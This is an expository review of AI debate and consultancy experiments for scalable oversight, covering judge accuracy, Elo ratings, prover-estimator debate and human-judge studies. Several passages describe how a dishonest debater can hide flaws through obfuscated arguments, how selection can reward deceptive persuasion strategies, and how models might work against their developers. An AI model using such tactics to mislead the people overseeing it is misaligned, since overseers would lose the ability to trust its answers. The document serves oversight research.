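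Selection also rewards whatever else sways the judge, such as length. Suppose each draft's score in the model is the sum of substance and surface appeal, which vary independently with standard deviations of 60 and 80 points. The total then has a standard deviation of 100, and best-of-16 adds 177 points, 64 from better substance and 113 from surface appeal. If both sides gain the same surface appeal, it cancels out and accuracy doesn't suffer. The judge is worse off if the false side gains more, which could happen because a debater unconcerned with the facts has more freedom in what to write.

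The truth advantage may also come partly from the models' training. Khan and colleagues noted that RLHF had made their models tend towards honesty, and that debate might not work with deceptive models. A model that argues badly for false answers because its training discourages lying would show a truth advantage even if false answers were no harder to argue for than true ones. Rewarding such a model for winning could make it less reluctant to lie.

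### Obfuscated arguments

The debate about primes works because Bob can find the false half. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises when Bob can't. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an example from her work.

Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows she is wrong but doesn't reveal the factors. Alice splits the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. The range he challenges probably contains no factor, so Alice probably survives. If a debate has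 three rounds and one of the ten subclaims in each round is false, guessing finds the flaw about once in 1,000 debates.

The judge can't believe Bob just because he says there must be a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, correct argument. Barnes and her colleagues ran into this problem in debates between people about physics questions, so it isn't confined to cryptography.

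Rewarding debaters for winning selects for arguments that their opponents can't answer, whether the arguments are sound or have well-hidden flaws. The stories Khan and colleagues used are a poor test of this danger because they are short enough to give an honest debater a fair chance of finding the passage that exposes a lie. A large computer program or a long proof would give a dishonest debater many more places to hide a flaw.

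Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which an honest debater can always win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a liar who uses exponentially more. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. For a change to a program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, although debate was meant to limit the examination to the disputed part.

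### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 proposal still narrows down the debate but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks the problem into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each one is to be true.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns an initial reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's probability favours her answer.
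2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws a combination at random from Bob's probabilities, works out what it implies for the original claim and compares this with his earlier probability. Alice gains on average if she was right about the direction of his error, and loses if she was wrong.
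5. Alice picks a subclaim to pursue, and the process repeats. In the last round the judge checks the remaining claim directly, and Bob's probability is scored against the judge's answer.

The stakes rise with each round, so an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob in an error earns back more than she lost before.

Suppose that one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate will be off by only ten percentage points. If she hides a flaw the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so obfuscation earns her very little.

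Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest Alice earns an average of at least 1 ÷ *ρ*^(*d*+1) against any Bob, where *d* is the depth of the debate and *ρ* measures how sensitive her argument is to small errors. They also prove that for every Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob who can limit her:

Alice's average payoff ≤ (share of her answers that are correct) ÷ *ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*

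Bob can reduce the error term *η* by using more computing power, so Alice earns less if she often answers incorrectly, even when neither debater can find the flaws in her arguments.

The guarantee for an honest Alice requires her to know the correct answer to every subclaim she uses and to make a stable argument. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρ* × *ε* of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be flawed before they were no longer a majority, so *ρ* is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all hold, *ρ* is 100, because a 1% chance of error at each step could be enough to make the conclusion false.

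If the only arguments Alice can find are unstable, the protocol rejects them even when they are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to proof-checking software. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 revision corrects.

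The limit on a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on stability, but it holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The bound on Bob's computing effort includes a factor of *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 128 for two subclaims, 163,840 for five and more than ten billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him using the correct answers, so training would have to find him some other way. The limit also requires the judge's answers in the last round to be right, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to future work.

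These guarantees don't extend to the debates that Khan and colleagues ran. In prover-estimator debate the judge rules only on one small claim at the end, but in their debates persuasive writing can affect the verdict at any point.

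## Tournament experiments with language model judges

Khan and colleagues found that debate helped a language model judge considerably, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. The evidence for the second finding is weaker because the debaters also differed in other ways.

### Accuracy with the strongest debater

GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had the highest average rating across the three model judges. When two copies of it debated each other, a GPT-4-Turbo judge picked the correct answer 76% of the time. The same judge scored 48% with no help and 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed about 62% of the gap. With a single consultant, the judge scored 54%.

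Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy both on the 47 questions that people also judged and on a larger set of 400. A score near 76% has a standard error of about six points on the smaller set and about two on the larger.

On the larger set, the researchers gave the same transcripts to weaker judges. Debate still outperformed consultancy with each judge, but it recovered less of the gap. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the researchers said debate had helped Claude 2.1 only slightly and had shown no clear benefit for GPT-3.5-Turbo. He thought a useful judge had to be at least about as capable as GPT-4.

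Some of the remaining errors came from the judge, since accuracy improved when the researchers changed only the judge. Having GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate three times and taking the majority verdict raised accuracy by about four points. Showing it two to four past debates with the correct answers marked raised accuracy by up to six. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the human debates collected by Michael and colleagues. Training it to predict the correct answer made it as accurate as Claude 2.1, but training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning made it worse.

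Model judges were less accurate when they could question the debaters between rounds. Relying on their most confident verdicts didn't help much either, because GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident as a judge.

### Ratings, truth advantage and accuracy

In the tournament, Khan and colleagues found that models had higher ratings when they argued for correct answers. At least on these stories, the truth was easier to defend than a falsehood, as Irving and colleagues had hoped.

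The truth advantage was also larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Debaters near the top of the ranking were better than those near the bottom at arguing for both correct and incorrect answers, but their lead was larger for correct ones. In theory, persuasion helps the judge only if this pattern holds.

In the self-play debates, judge accuracy rose with the debater's rating, and the researchers describe the correlation as strong. The Elo formula predicts this rise because the truth advantage grows with rating, so these debates test whether the ratings hold for new questions and for matches between equals. For the strongest debater, judge accuracy of 75.6% implies a truth advantage of about 196 points (400 × log₁₀(0.756 ÷ 0.244)).

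Khan and colleagues concluded that training models to win debates may produce more truthful outcomes. They called their result "weak evidence" that debate reveals the truth when both sides argue as well as possible.

### Better models or more selection

The correlation across 20 debaters doesn't show that making a particular debater more persuasive will help the judge. GPT-4-Turbo may understand the stories better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, which would help it both win debates and expose false claims. Debater ratings and judge accuracy would then rise together even if persuasiveness didn't help the judge.

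The 20 debaters came from only four models, and Khan and colleagues found that the underlying model was the strongest indicator of how persuasive a debater was. The table compares differences within and between models, using their published win rates with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The Elo formula converts each win rate into points.

| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | Stronger debater's win rate | Gap in points |
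|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, one argument | 77.4% | 214 |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 | Claude 2.1, one argument | 59.9% | 70 |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-16 | Claude 2.1, best-of-4 | 55.6% | 39 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-4 | 53.4% | 24 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-8 | 50.4% | 3 |
| Claude 2.1, one argument | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | 57.7% | 54 |
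| GPT-4-Turbo, one argument | Claude 2.1, one argument | 58.2% | 58 |

Selection helped the weakest model most. Going from one argument to best-of-16, GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 214 points, Claude 2.1 about 109, and GPT-4-Turbo about 73. GPT-4-Turbo's total includes 49 points from one argument to best-of-4, estimated indirectly through a shared opponent. Even with best-of-16, GPT-3.5-Turbo lost to Claude 2.1 with a single argument. With one argument each, GPT-4-Turbo was about 325 points ahead of GPT-3.5-Turbo, based on adding the intermediate gaps between them. That is more than four times what selection added to GPT-4-Turbo.

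GPT-4-Turbo's gains had also almost stopped by best-of-8. The higher temperature at best-of-32 can't explain this, because best-of-8 and best-of-16 used the same temperature. It seems more likely that GPT-4-Turbo was running out of arguments the preference model would score higher.

Gains this small make an effect on accuracy hard to see within GPT-4-Turbo alone. If the whole 24-point gain between best-of-4 and best-of-16 had gone into its truth advantage, raising that advantage from 172 to 196 points, judge accuracy would have risen from about 73% to 76%. That increase is not much more than the standard error on 400 questions. The wide range of base models made a trend visible, but also made its cause harder to identify.

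Khan and colleagues reduced this problem in one comparison by including only the best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. This left out GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest model, and the debaters that used critiques. Accuracy still rose with win rate, though the trend could partly reflect the difference between the two remaining models.

A later paper, *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, used a single seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model for a set of debates about QuALITY stories and varied only the debating strategy in the prompt. The initial strategies came in seven families, such as rationality, flattery, authority and deception. Each generation, a tournament rated the strategies, the worst half in each family was dropped, and a language model wrote variations on the rest. After 20 generations, the correlation between a strategy's rating and judge accuracy on test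 questions was 0.892.

That correlation is striking for debaters with the same knowledge and reading ability, but it overstates the benefit of debating skill. The experiment used only ten test questions, and one of the seven families was deliberately bad. That family started with instructions such as using incoherent arguments, and the researchers kept its worst performers instead of its best. Including these debaters widens the range of ratings and probably strengthens the correlation, but it doesn't show that a good debater helps the judge more by becoming very good.

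In another run, with 100 questions, rationality led the ratings for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. The researchers warned against optimising for persuasion alone because doing so can reward deceptive strategies.

Arnesen and colleagues also started from a single model and found that training it to win debates raised judge accuracy by four percentage points. Given both studies, differences between base models probably don't explain the whole trend.

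### Changing the judge and the preference model

Khan and colleagues found that accuracy also rose with the debater's rating when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, so the trend didn't depend on GPT-4-Turbo being both preference model and judge. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge at every level of debater strength.

A matching preference model seems to strengthen the trend, since accuracy was lower and less closely linked to rating when GPT-4-Base selected the arguments. This is also indirect evidence that selection matters, because the four base models were the same as before. If they had produced the whole trend, changing the preference model should have made little difference.

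The result is a concern for developers who might select arguments with a model and then show them to people, whose preferences will differ from the model's. But GPT-4-Base has a position bias, so the drop in accuracy could come from bad selection as easily as from mismatched preferences.

### Better arguments or better quotations

The trend may also arise because stronger debaters quote the story better. Khan and colleagues counted the quotes in a subset of the self-play debates and found that best-of-N and critique-and-refinement both increased the average number of verified quotes for every model. GPT-4-Turbo relied mostly on verified quotes, which the researchers thought was probably one reason for its higher rating. Claude models quoted more often but used shorter passages. Weaker debaters repeated quotes more and were more likely to invent them.

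The instructions told debaters that verified quotes were crucial and told the judge to ignore unverified ones. A preference model with similar instructions will tend to choose arguments that contain good quotations, so a debater can become more persuasive by the tournament's measure mainly by supporting its case with the text.

The experiment with and without the quote tool supports the same conclusion, since the judge did worst without quotes and best with quotes alone. Quotes also directly affected verdicts in a test on 150 questions with the stricter judge prompt. Relabelling the correct debater's verified quotes as unverified lowered accuracy, while relabelling the incorrect debater's verified quotes left it high.

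Better quotation would explain why persuasiveness favoured the truth. Both sides search the same story, but the story usually contains stronger support for the correct answer, so searching well helps a debater more when it is defending that answer. If so, the result is real but depends on having a trusted text to quote. Khan and colleagues expected useful forms of debate to need some kind of verifiable evidence, such as experimental data in physics.

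The experiment with the quote tool used only one debater, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16. It shows that accuracy is lower without the tool, but not whether accuracy would still rise as debaters became more persuasive. Testing that would require repeating the tournament with the quote tool switched off.

Replies should matter less if the judge mainly needs good evidence from each side, and several results suggest they do. More rounds of debate didn't make model judges more accurate. The researchers inferred that the incorrect debater also became more persuasive as a debate went on, and thought better quotations from the correct debater might prevent this.

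Arnesen and colleagues tested more directly whether replies help judges, with a method they call double consultancy. Two consultants argue for opposing answers without seeing each other's arguments, and the judge reads both. Judges were right 77% of the time, close to their accuracy in debate. Either the debaters weren't refuting each other effectively or the judge wasn't benefiting from their refutations.

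*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a similar result on code and logic problems, where one model proposes an answer and another criticises it. Removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference to the judge, and a single independent critique provided most of the benefit. Those tasks have no hidden story, so the results are little evidence about quotation, but they add to the doubt that debate works because of longer exchanges.

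### A replication without selection

*Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* describes a small replication that Fleming ran during a course on AI alignment, using the public code from the 2024 experiments. GPT-4-Turbo played every role on 40 questions. The run took about four hours and cost around $60.

| Condition | Correct out of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, without the story | 16 | 40% |
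| Debate | 33 | 82.5% |
| Interactive debate | 30 | 75% |
| Judge with the story | 34 | 85% |

Debate more than doubled the judge's accuracy, bringing it close to that of a judge who could read the story. Fleming reports an average of 57.5% for consultancy, but this doesn't match his own counts. The judge was right 13 times out of 40 when the consultant defended the wrong answer and 39 times out of 40 when the consultant defended the right one. That averages 65%, which is still lower than the judge's accuracy with debate.

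The replication supports the finding that debate helps a judge who can't see the story. It doesn't test whether more persuasive debaters help more, because every debater wrote one argument per round, with no selection. Fleming chose this setting to see whether debate works without optimisation.

His debaters gave the judge 82.5% accuracy without selection, higher than the 75.6% that Khan and colleagues reported with best-of-16. This comparison is too imprecise to count for or against the trend, because his 40 questions give a standard error of about six points and the two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty.

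He originally planned to use a Llama model without the usual fine-tuning, because training that encourages honesty might explain why models argue better for correct answers, but technical problems and lack of time prevented this.

### The dispute over generality

When the researchers announced their paper on an online forum, one commenter praised the work but thought the abstract overstated the results. The abstract claimed that debate consistently helped models and people answer questions, without mentioning that the experiments used one dataset and judges whose only disadvantage was missing information. The commenter thought that hiding a passage from an otherwise equal judge might be quite different from supervising a more intelligent system. He suggested a more natural test, in which a weaker model judges debates about physics questions and its accuracy is compared with its accuracy when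 it tries to solve them itself.

A second commenter, who had not yet read the paper, objected that "Leads to More Truthful Answers" in the title sounds like a general law, and that people working on AI policy might take it for one. They suggested that "led" would have limited the claim to one set of experiments. The first commenter disagreed, saying that short titles can't include every qualification and that abstracts and summaries matter more.

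One of the researchers accepted the criticism of the abstract and promised to revise it. The published version has the same title but says that the finding is "on the QuALITY comprehension task" and that the judges are otherwise as capable as the debaters.

He also agreed that the link between rating and accuracy had been tested only on QuALITY, and wanted someone to try to reproduce it on other datasets. The team had already tried debate on tasks without a hidden text and found it generally didn't help. He considered this weak evidence against debate because the team had spent only a few weeks on those tasks and had not trained any models. He would see it as a more serious setback if a GPT-4 judge gained nothing from debates between much stronger models on questions where those models had a large lead over the judge.

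It is unclear from the reply how well the trend would hold under stronger pressure to persuade. The same researcher expected human debaters arguing before a GPT-4 judge to try strange strategies that exploited the model's weaknesses, and said he wouldn't be surprised if these broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. He didn't think this would count heavily against debate, since language models of the time were much easier to manipulate than people.

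Another commenter was surprised that "more persuasive" meant choosing among a model's outputs, with no training against the judge. The researchers replied that best-of-N reasonably approximates a moderate amount of reinforcement learning. They acknowledged that actual training could optimize much more strongly and produce a wider spread of ratings.

In its review of earlier work, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) says that persuasiveness improves results when the judge can't see the source text. Without this information gap, it notes, debate doesn't consistently beat a judge answering alone.

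## Experiments with a single adviser and no opponent

Without an opponent, a more persuasive adviser makes the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues found this with a GPT-4-Turbo judge when they selected consultants more heavily for persuasiveness. Part of the decline occurs because a consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

### Accuracy with stronger consultants

The judge was 54% accurate with a best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo consultant, which closed only about 13% of the gap to a judge who can read the story, compared with about 62% for debate. Human judges did better with the same consultants, though those arguing for the wrong answer still misled them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also reports no gain from a single expert. Accuracy was 51.25% before the expert's argument and 48.75% after, which is not a significant change.

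More capable judges were clearly more accurate when they read the story themselves but barely more accurate in consultancy, so consultancy recovered a smaller share of the gap for the strongest judges. GPT-4-Turbo was also most overconfident as a judge in consultancy.

Khan and colleagues then used best-of-N and critique-and-refinement to build a larger set of consultants. Judge accuracy fell as *N* grew and as the consultants' average win rate rose. Selection raised the win rate more for consultants with incorrect answers than for those with correct ones.

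They suggested that honesty training was responsible. RLHF tends to leave models good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for incorrect ones, so selection may help more on the incorrect side, where it can turn up deceptive approaches. They didn't test this, which would require consultants whose training hadn't encouraged honesty.

Earlier data suggest that models start out poor at defending wrong answers. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the consultant, human judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. The researchers suspected that judges could tell when the consultant was lying because it lied badly. But these results don't show whether selection would make it lie better.

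Another explanation, which doesn't depend on training, is that a judge may already accept most of a consultant's correct answers. Selection then has little room to raise that rate but plenty of room to raise the rate for incorrect answers.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Let *w*ᶜ be the consultant's win rate with correct answers and *w*ᴵ its win rate with incorrect ones. The judge is right when it accepts a correct answer or rejects an incorrect one, and each kind of assignment makes up half the cases:

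judge accuracy = ½ × *w*ᶜ + ½ × (1 − *w*ᴵ) = ½ + ½ × (*w*ᶜ − *w*ᴵ)

An accuracy of 54% therefore means that the judge accepted correct answers only eight percentage points more often than incorrect ones.

The consultant's average win rate *w* is halfway between the two, so *w*ᴵ = 2*w* − *w*ᶜ. Substituting this gives

judge accuracy = ½ + *w*ᶜ − *w*

Since *w*ᶜ can't exceed 1, accuracy can't exceed 1.5 − *w*.

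| Consultant's average win rate | Highest possible judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 50% |

A consultant is assigned the correct answer only half the time, so one that wins more than half the time must win with some incorrect answers, which limits the judge's accuracy. In Fleming's replication, the consultant won 82.5% of the time on average, so the judge's accuracy could be at most 67.5%, and it was 65%.

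The ceiling doesn't make accuracy fall with every gain in persuasiveness. If selection raised *w*ᶜ from 0.70 to 0.95 and *w*ᴵ from 0.40 to 0.45, the consultant would be more persuasive and accuracy would rise from 65% to 75%. The decline that Khan and colleagues observed is therefore partly an empirical finding about their consultants. The ceiling alone could account for an accuracy of 54% only if the average win rate were 96%. At any lower win rate, the judge must also have rejected some correct answers.

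The trend in accuracy against win rate is less purely empirical than the fitted line makes it look, because the fit includes an added point at 50% accuracy and a 100% win rate. The arithmetic guarantees that point, but it wasn't measured, and it pulls the right-hand end of the line down.

### Why debate between equals has no ceiling

In self-play, one of the two copies always wins, so the average win rate is 50% however persuasive the debater is, and judge accuracy can reach 100%. The debater's rating comes from matches against other debaters, so it can rise without accuracy falling.

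A debate between unequal opponents has the same ceiling on judge accuracy. If one debater wins 80% of its matches against another, averaged over both assignments, the judge can't be right more than 70% of the time. A consultant is in effect always in an unequal match, because no one argues against it.

The same selected arguments could therefore lower accuracy in consultancy and raise it in debate. In *Open consultancy*, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger (2024) noted that selection narrowed the gap in win rates between correct and incorrect consultants, but expected the gap to widen in log odds, the scale that underlies Elo ratings. The invented figures below show how both can happen.

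| | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a correct consultant | 90% | 96% |
| Judge accepts an incorrect consultant | 50% | 65% |
| Accuracy in consultancy | 70% | 65.5% |
| Predicted accuracy in debate | 90% | 93% |

The incorrect consultant gains 15 percentage points and the correct one gains six. On the Elo scale, however, the correct consultant gains about 170 points and the incorrect one about 108, because moving from 90% to 96% takes a larger improvement than moving from 50% to 65%. The debate prediction applies the Elo formula to the difference between the two and assumes that each argument is as convincing next to the opposing argument as it is alone. Roger used a similar assumption in one of his models and called it somewhat unrealistic.

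### More questions and more votes

When Khan and colleagues ran up to six rounds, judge accuracy rose with the number of rounds in consultancy but not in debate. Consultants became less persuasive whether they argued for the correct or the incorrect answer, but accuracy rose because the drop was larger for the incorrect ones. The researchers thought that asking more questions made the judge less inclined to agree with whatever the consultant told it. Kenton and colleagues compared one round with three on a wider range of tasks and found no significant difference in either consultancy or debate.

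Majority voting had added about four points to accuracy in debate, but it reduced accuracy in consultancy by up to half a point. Khan and colleagues took this as further evidence that stronger judges do worse with consultants, but with 400 questions a change that small could easily be chance. It's safer to conclude that voting didn't help. Voting corrects errors that vary from one reading to the next, but a one-sided transcript probably misleads the judge in the same way each time.

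### The objection that consultancy is a weak baseline

Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on all their tasks, but they thought consultancy was probably easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They would have counted it as strong evidence for debate if judges had done much better with it than when answering alone, or had matched judges who could read the article, but neither happened.

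The objection is more to assigning the adviser's answer by coin toss than to using a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge. But a model in ordinary use gives its own best answer. A judge who accepted the answers GPT-4-Turbo gave after reading the story would have been right 92.5% of the time, compared with 76% for judges using debate.

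Accepting every answer works only while the model is honest and right. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that, because current models are mostly truthful, a protocol with no real oversight can outscore any method that relies on a weak judge. It proposes measuring how much more reward a model gets for arguing for the true answer than for the false one. This is a reason to keep assigning the consultant's answer by coin toss. With an even split, accuracy is 50% plus half of *w*ᶜ − *w*ᴵ, the difference between the consultant's win rates when arguing for the correct and incorrect answers. If the consultant earns one point per win, an accuracy of 54% means it earns on average only 0.08 points more for arguing for the true answer.

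Another option is to keep the assigned answers but have the judge hear both sides. In what Arnesen and colleagues call ensembled consultancy, the judge evaluates one consultant for each answer in separate sessions, and the two results are averaged. Suppose the judge gives the correct answer a 95% chance after hearing its consultant, and the incorrect answer a 90% chance after hearing the other. The correct answer then averages 52.5% and wins, even though the judge believed both consultants. This removes the ceiling because only the difference between the judge's two confidence levels matters. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes double consultancy, where the judge reads both arguments together, as its strongest baseline.

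### Letting the consultant choose its answer

Roger's proposal, open consultancy, drops the coin toss. Developers train a model to choose an answer and argue for it as convincingly as possible, then accept whichever answer the trained model chooses. If true answers are easier to argue for, even a deceptive model gets more reward for choosing them, so training should push it towards the truth.

Roger argued that this, like ordinary consultancy, works when the best case for the correct answer is more convincing than the best case for the incorrect one. The consultant can compare the two cases before it commits, while the judge in ordinary consultancy sees only one case and has to guess how good the other would have been. If the two cases are equally convincing, a hostile model could choose the wrong answer every time, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. Roger replied that in this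 situation the judge has no reason to consult an AI.

He gave a 70% chance that open consultancy, with a consultant trained by reinforcement learning, would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY. He thought ordinary consultancy scored badly mainly because judges' verdicts were noisy.

Khan, who led the 2024 experiments, disagreed. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert who heard only one of them might accept it. In debate, the judge has to compare the two. He saw no reason to assume that truth is more convincing than falsehood in consultancy, where the judge hears only one side. He did think open consultancy was a better baseline for AI control, the study of how to use models safely when they may be working against their developers. Another researcher replied that the fair comparison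 for open consultancy was a version of debate in which a debater also chooses its side.

Kenton and colleagues tested both open versions without running new conversations. They asked the consultant model to answer each question directly, then kept only the consultancies in which it had argued for that answer. For open debate, they reused the existing debates and labelled the debater defending the model's own answer as the protagonist. The model's answers were right on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the questions without a hidden text and 71% of the questions with images.

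In open consultancy, judges followed the consultant about as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one, and their accuracy was high when it was right and low when it was wrong. In open debate, judges followed wrong choices much less often, but they were somewhat less accurate when the protagonist was right.

The effect of this trade on overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. On the reading tasks, the model chooses correctly 88% of the time, so a judge who loses one point of accuracy on correct choices must gain more than seven on incorrect ones to break even. On the image tasks, a gain of two and a half points is enough. Open consultancy produced higher overall accuracy on the reading tasks. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both methods, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

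Kenton and colleagues considered the wrong choices more important, because they were interested in using judges' verdicts to train models. If a consultant wins as often with wrong answers as with correct ones, training on the verdicts would not teach it to avoid mistakes and could reinforce them. Open debate would reward those mistakes less often.

Judges were also worse at catching wrong answers in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy, but they were about as accurate when the consultant was right. Kenton and colleagues suspected that this was because the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average, while a coin toss assigns wrong answers on easy and hard questions alike. If so, results from assigned consultancy overstate how well a judge would catch a consultant's honest mistakes.

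After Roger questioned the first published figures, Kenton and colleagues looked for errors and issued corrected results in July 2024, which mainly raised the accuracy of open consultancy. Roger also pointed out that they had scored the judge's verdict, whereas he had proposed training the consultant and then trusting its choice. Their consultants had no such training, so the experiment couldn't show whether a consultant rewarded for persuasion would keep choosing the answer it believed or switch to whichever was easier to defend. Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants by reinforcement, but assigned them the answers to defend.

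## Experiments with human judges

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, people were more accurate judges than language models, and both did better with debate than with consultancy. There is much less evidence that more persuasive debaters help people. That evidence comes mainly from one experiment with two weaker debaters, which argued about different questions from the strongest debater.

### Choosing the judges

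Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through the annotation company Pareto, trained them, and kept 21 after a trial phase, based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. They didn't use the correct answers to choose judges, because real supervisors wouldn't have them. But on questions with a clear answer, people who agree with the majority are usually right, so the 21 were probably better judges than average.

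Reading a debate about a story teaches the judge something about it, so the researchers never showed judges a second question about the same story. That left 200 usable questions, and they set 47 aside for the final test. Over four weeks, the judges made 953 judgements on those 47 questions. Each judge saw a question only once, as either a debate or a consultancy. Some debates and consultancies were interactive, while in the static ones the judge only read a finished transcript. Each judge read a newly generated transcript, and nobody received feedback that might have taught them to spot the debaters' habits.

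### Accuracy with the strongest debater

Judges picked the correct answer in 88% of debates between two copies of GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, and 78% of the time when a single copy acted as consultant. Debate's advantage over consultancy was statistically significant in both the static (*p* = 0.001) and interactive (*p* = 0.048) versions, although the interactive result was only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

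Both methods used the same 47 questions, so the comparison between them is fair. The naive baseline of 60% is less reliable because it comes from a separate batch of 24 questions. If the two sets differ in difficulty, the baseline could be off by several points, but probably not by 28.

The share of the gap that debate recovered depends on how well people would do with the whole story. If they would score 89%, as QuALITY's annotators did on hard questions, debate recovered about 97% of the gap. If they would score 100%, it recovered 70%. A perfect score is possible because every reader who wasn't rushed had answered these questions correctly. The GPT-4-Turbo judge recovered about 62%.

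People were also far better than GPT-4-Turbo at telling correct consultants from incorrect ones. Their accuracy was 78%, so they accepted correct consultants 56 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, compared with eight points for the model. Even so, most of their errors in consultancy came from being misled by consultants with wrong answers.

Judges were exactly as accurate in interactive debate, where they could question the debaters, as in static debate. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because a judge who can ask questions can direct the debate towards whatever is still unclear. Questions may not have helped because an opponent who has read the story already raises most of those a judge would think of.

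Human judges were more often correct when they were more confident. They gave 65% of their static debate verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. The remaining verdicts must have been correct about 77% of the time. The human judges were underconfident in debate, unlike the model judges, which had been overconfident.

Pooling the verdicts of several judges on the same question raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Adding up the judges' confidence in each answer gave the best results. Because every judge had read a different transcript, pooling evened out both careless reading and unusually weak debates. Khan and colleagues couldn't tell which of these effects mattered more.

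### The test with weaker debaters

In January 2024 the researchers gave human judges 32 new questions argued by two models weaker than the main test's debater, which was rated 141. One was Claude 2.1 with best-of-4, which the model judges had rated 79 on average, and the other was GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, rated −60. GPT-4-Turbo selected the arguments for all three. The judges made 519 judgements across debates and consultancies.

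The consultancies give a measure of how persuasive each model was to people. With the same symbols as before, where *w* is the consultant's average win rate,

accuracy with correct consultants − accuracy with incorrect consultants = *w*ᶜ − (1 − *w*ᴵ) = 2*w* − 1

A consultant that wins half the time produces no difference, while one that wins 70% of the time produces a difference of 40 points. Both weaker models produced a much smaller difference than GPT-4-Turbo, so people found them less persuasive.

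Judges were also less accurate in debates between copies of the weaker models than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, where their accuracy ranged from 86% to 92% in static debate. The debater that persuaded people most also helped them most, which agrees with the results from model judges.

People did about equally well with GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1 as debaters, although Claude 2.1's Elo rating is 139 points higher. Their performance differed more between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, whose ratings are only 62 points apart. According to the Elo formula, a model judge would prefer Claude 2.1 to GPT-3.5-Turbo 69% of the time, and GPT-4-Turbo to Claude 2.1 59% of the time.

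Khan and colleagues concluded that people and language models differ in what persuades them. If so, a developer who used model judges to choose between these two weaker debaters would have picked the one they rated higher and gained almost nothing for human judges. Selecting arguments to suit GPT-4-Turbo doesn't seem to explain the mismatch. GPT-3.5-Turbo's arguments were selected more heavily, which should have raised its rating more with model judges than with people, yet the model judges rated it far lower.

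The sample could also be too small to detect a real difference. If the 519 judgements were split evenly between the two models and the two methods, each accuracy figure rests on about 130 judgements. At 80% accuracy, the standard error would be about 3.5 points for each figure and about five points for the difference between two debaters. People also did not judge any matches between different debaters, so there are no human ratings to compare with the model ratings.

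The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo has two other weaknesses. The 32 questions may have been harder than the 47 in the main test. The three debaters also came from different base models, so, as in the tournament, the result may be due to the models' ability and not their persuasiveness.

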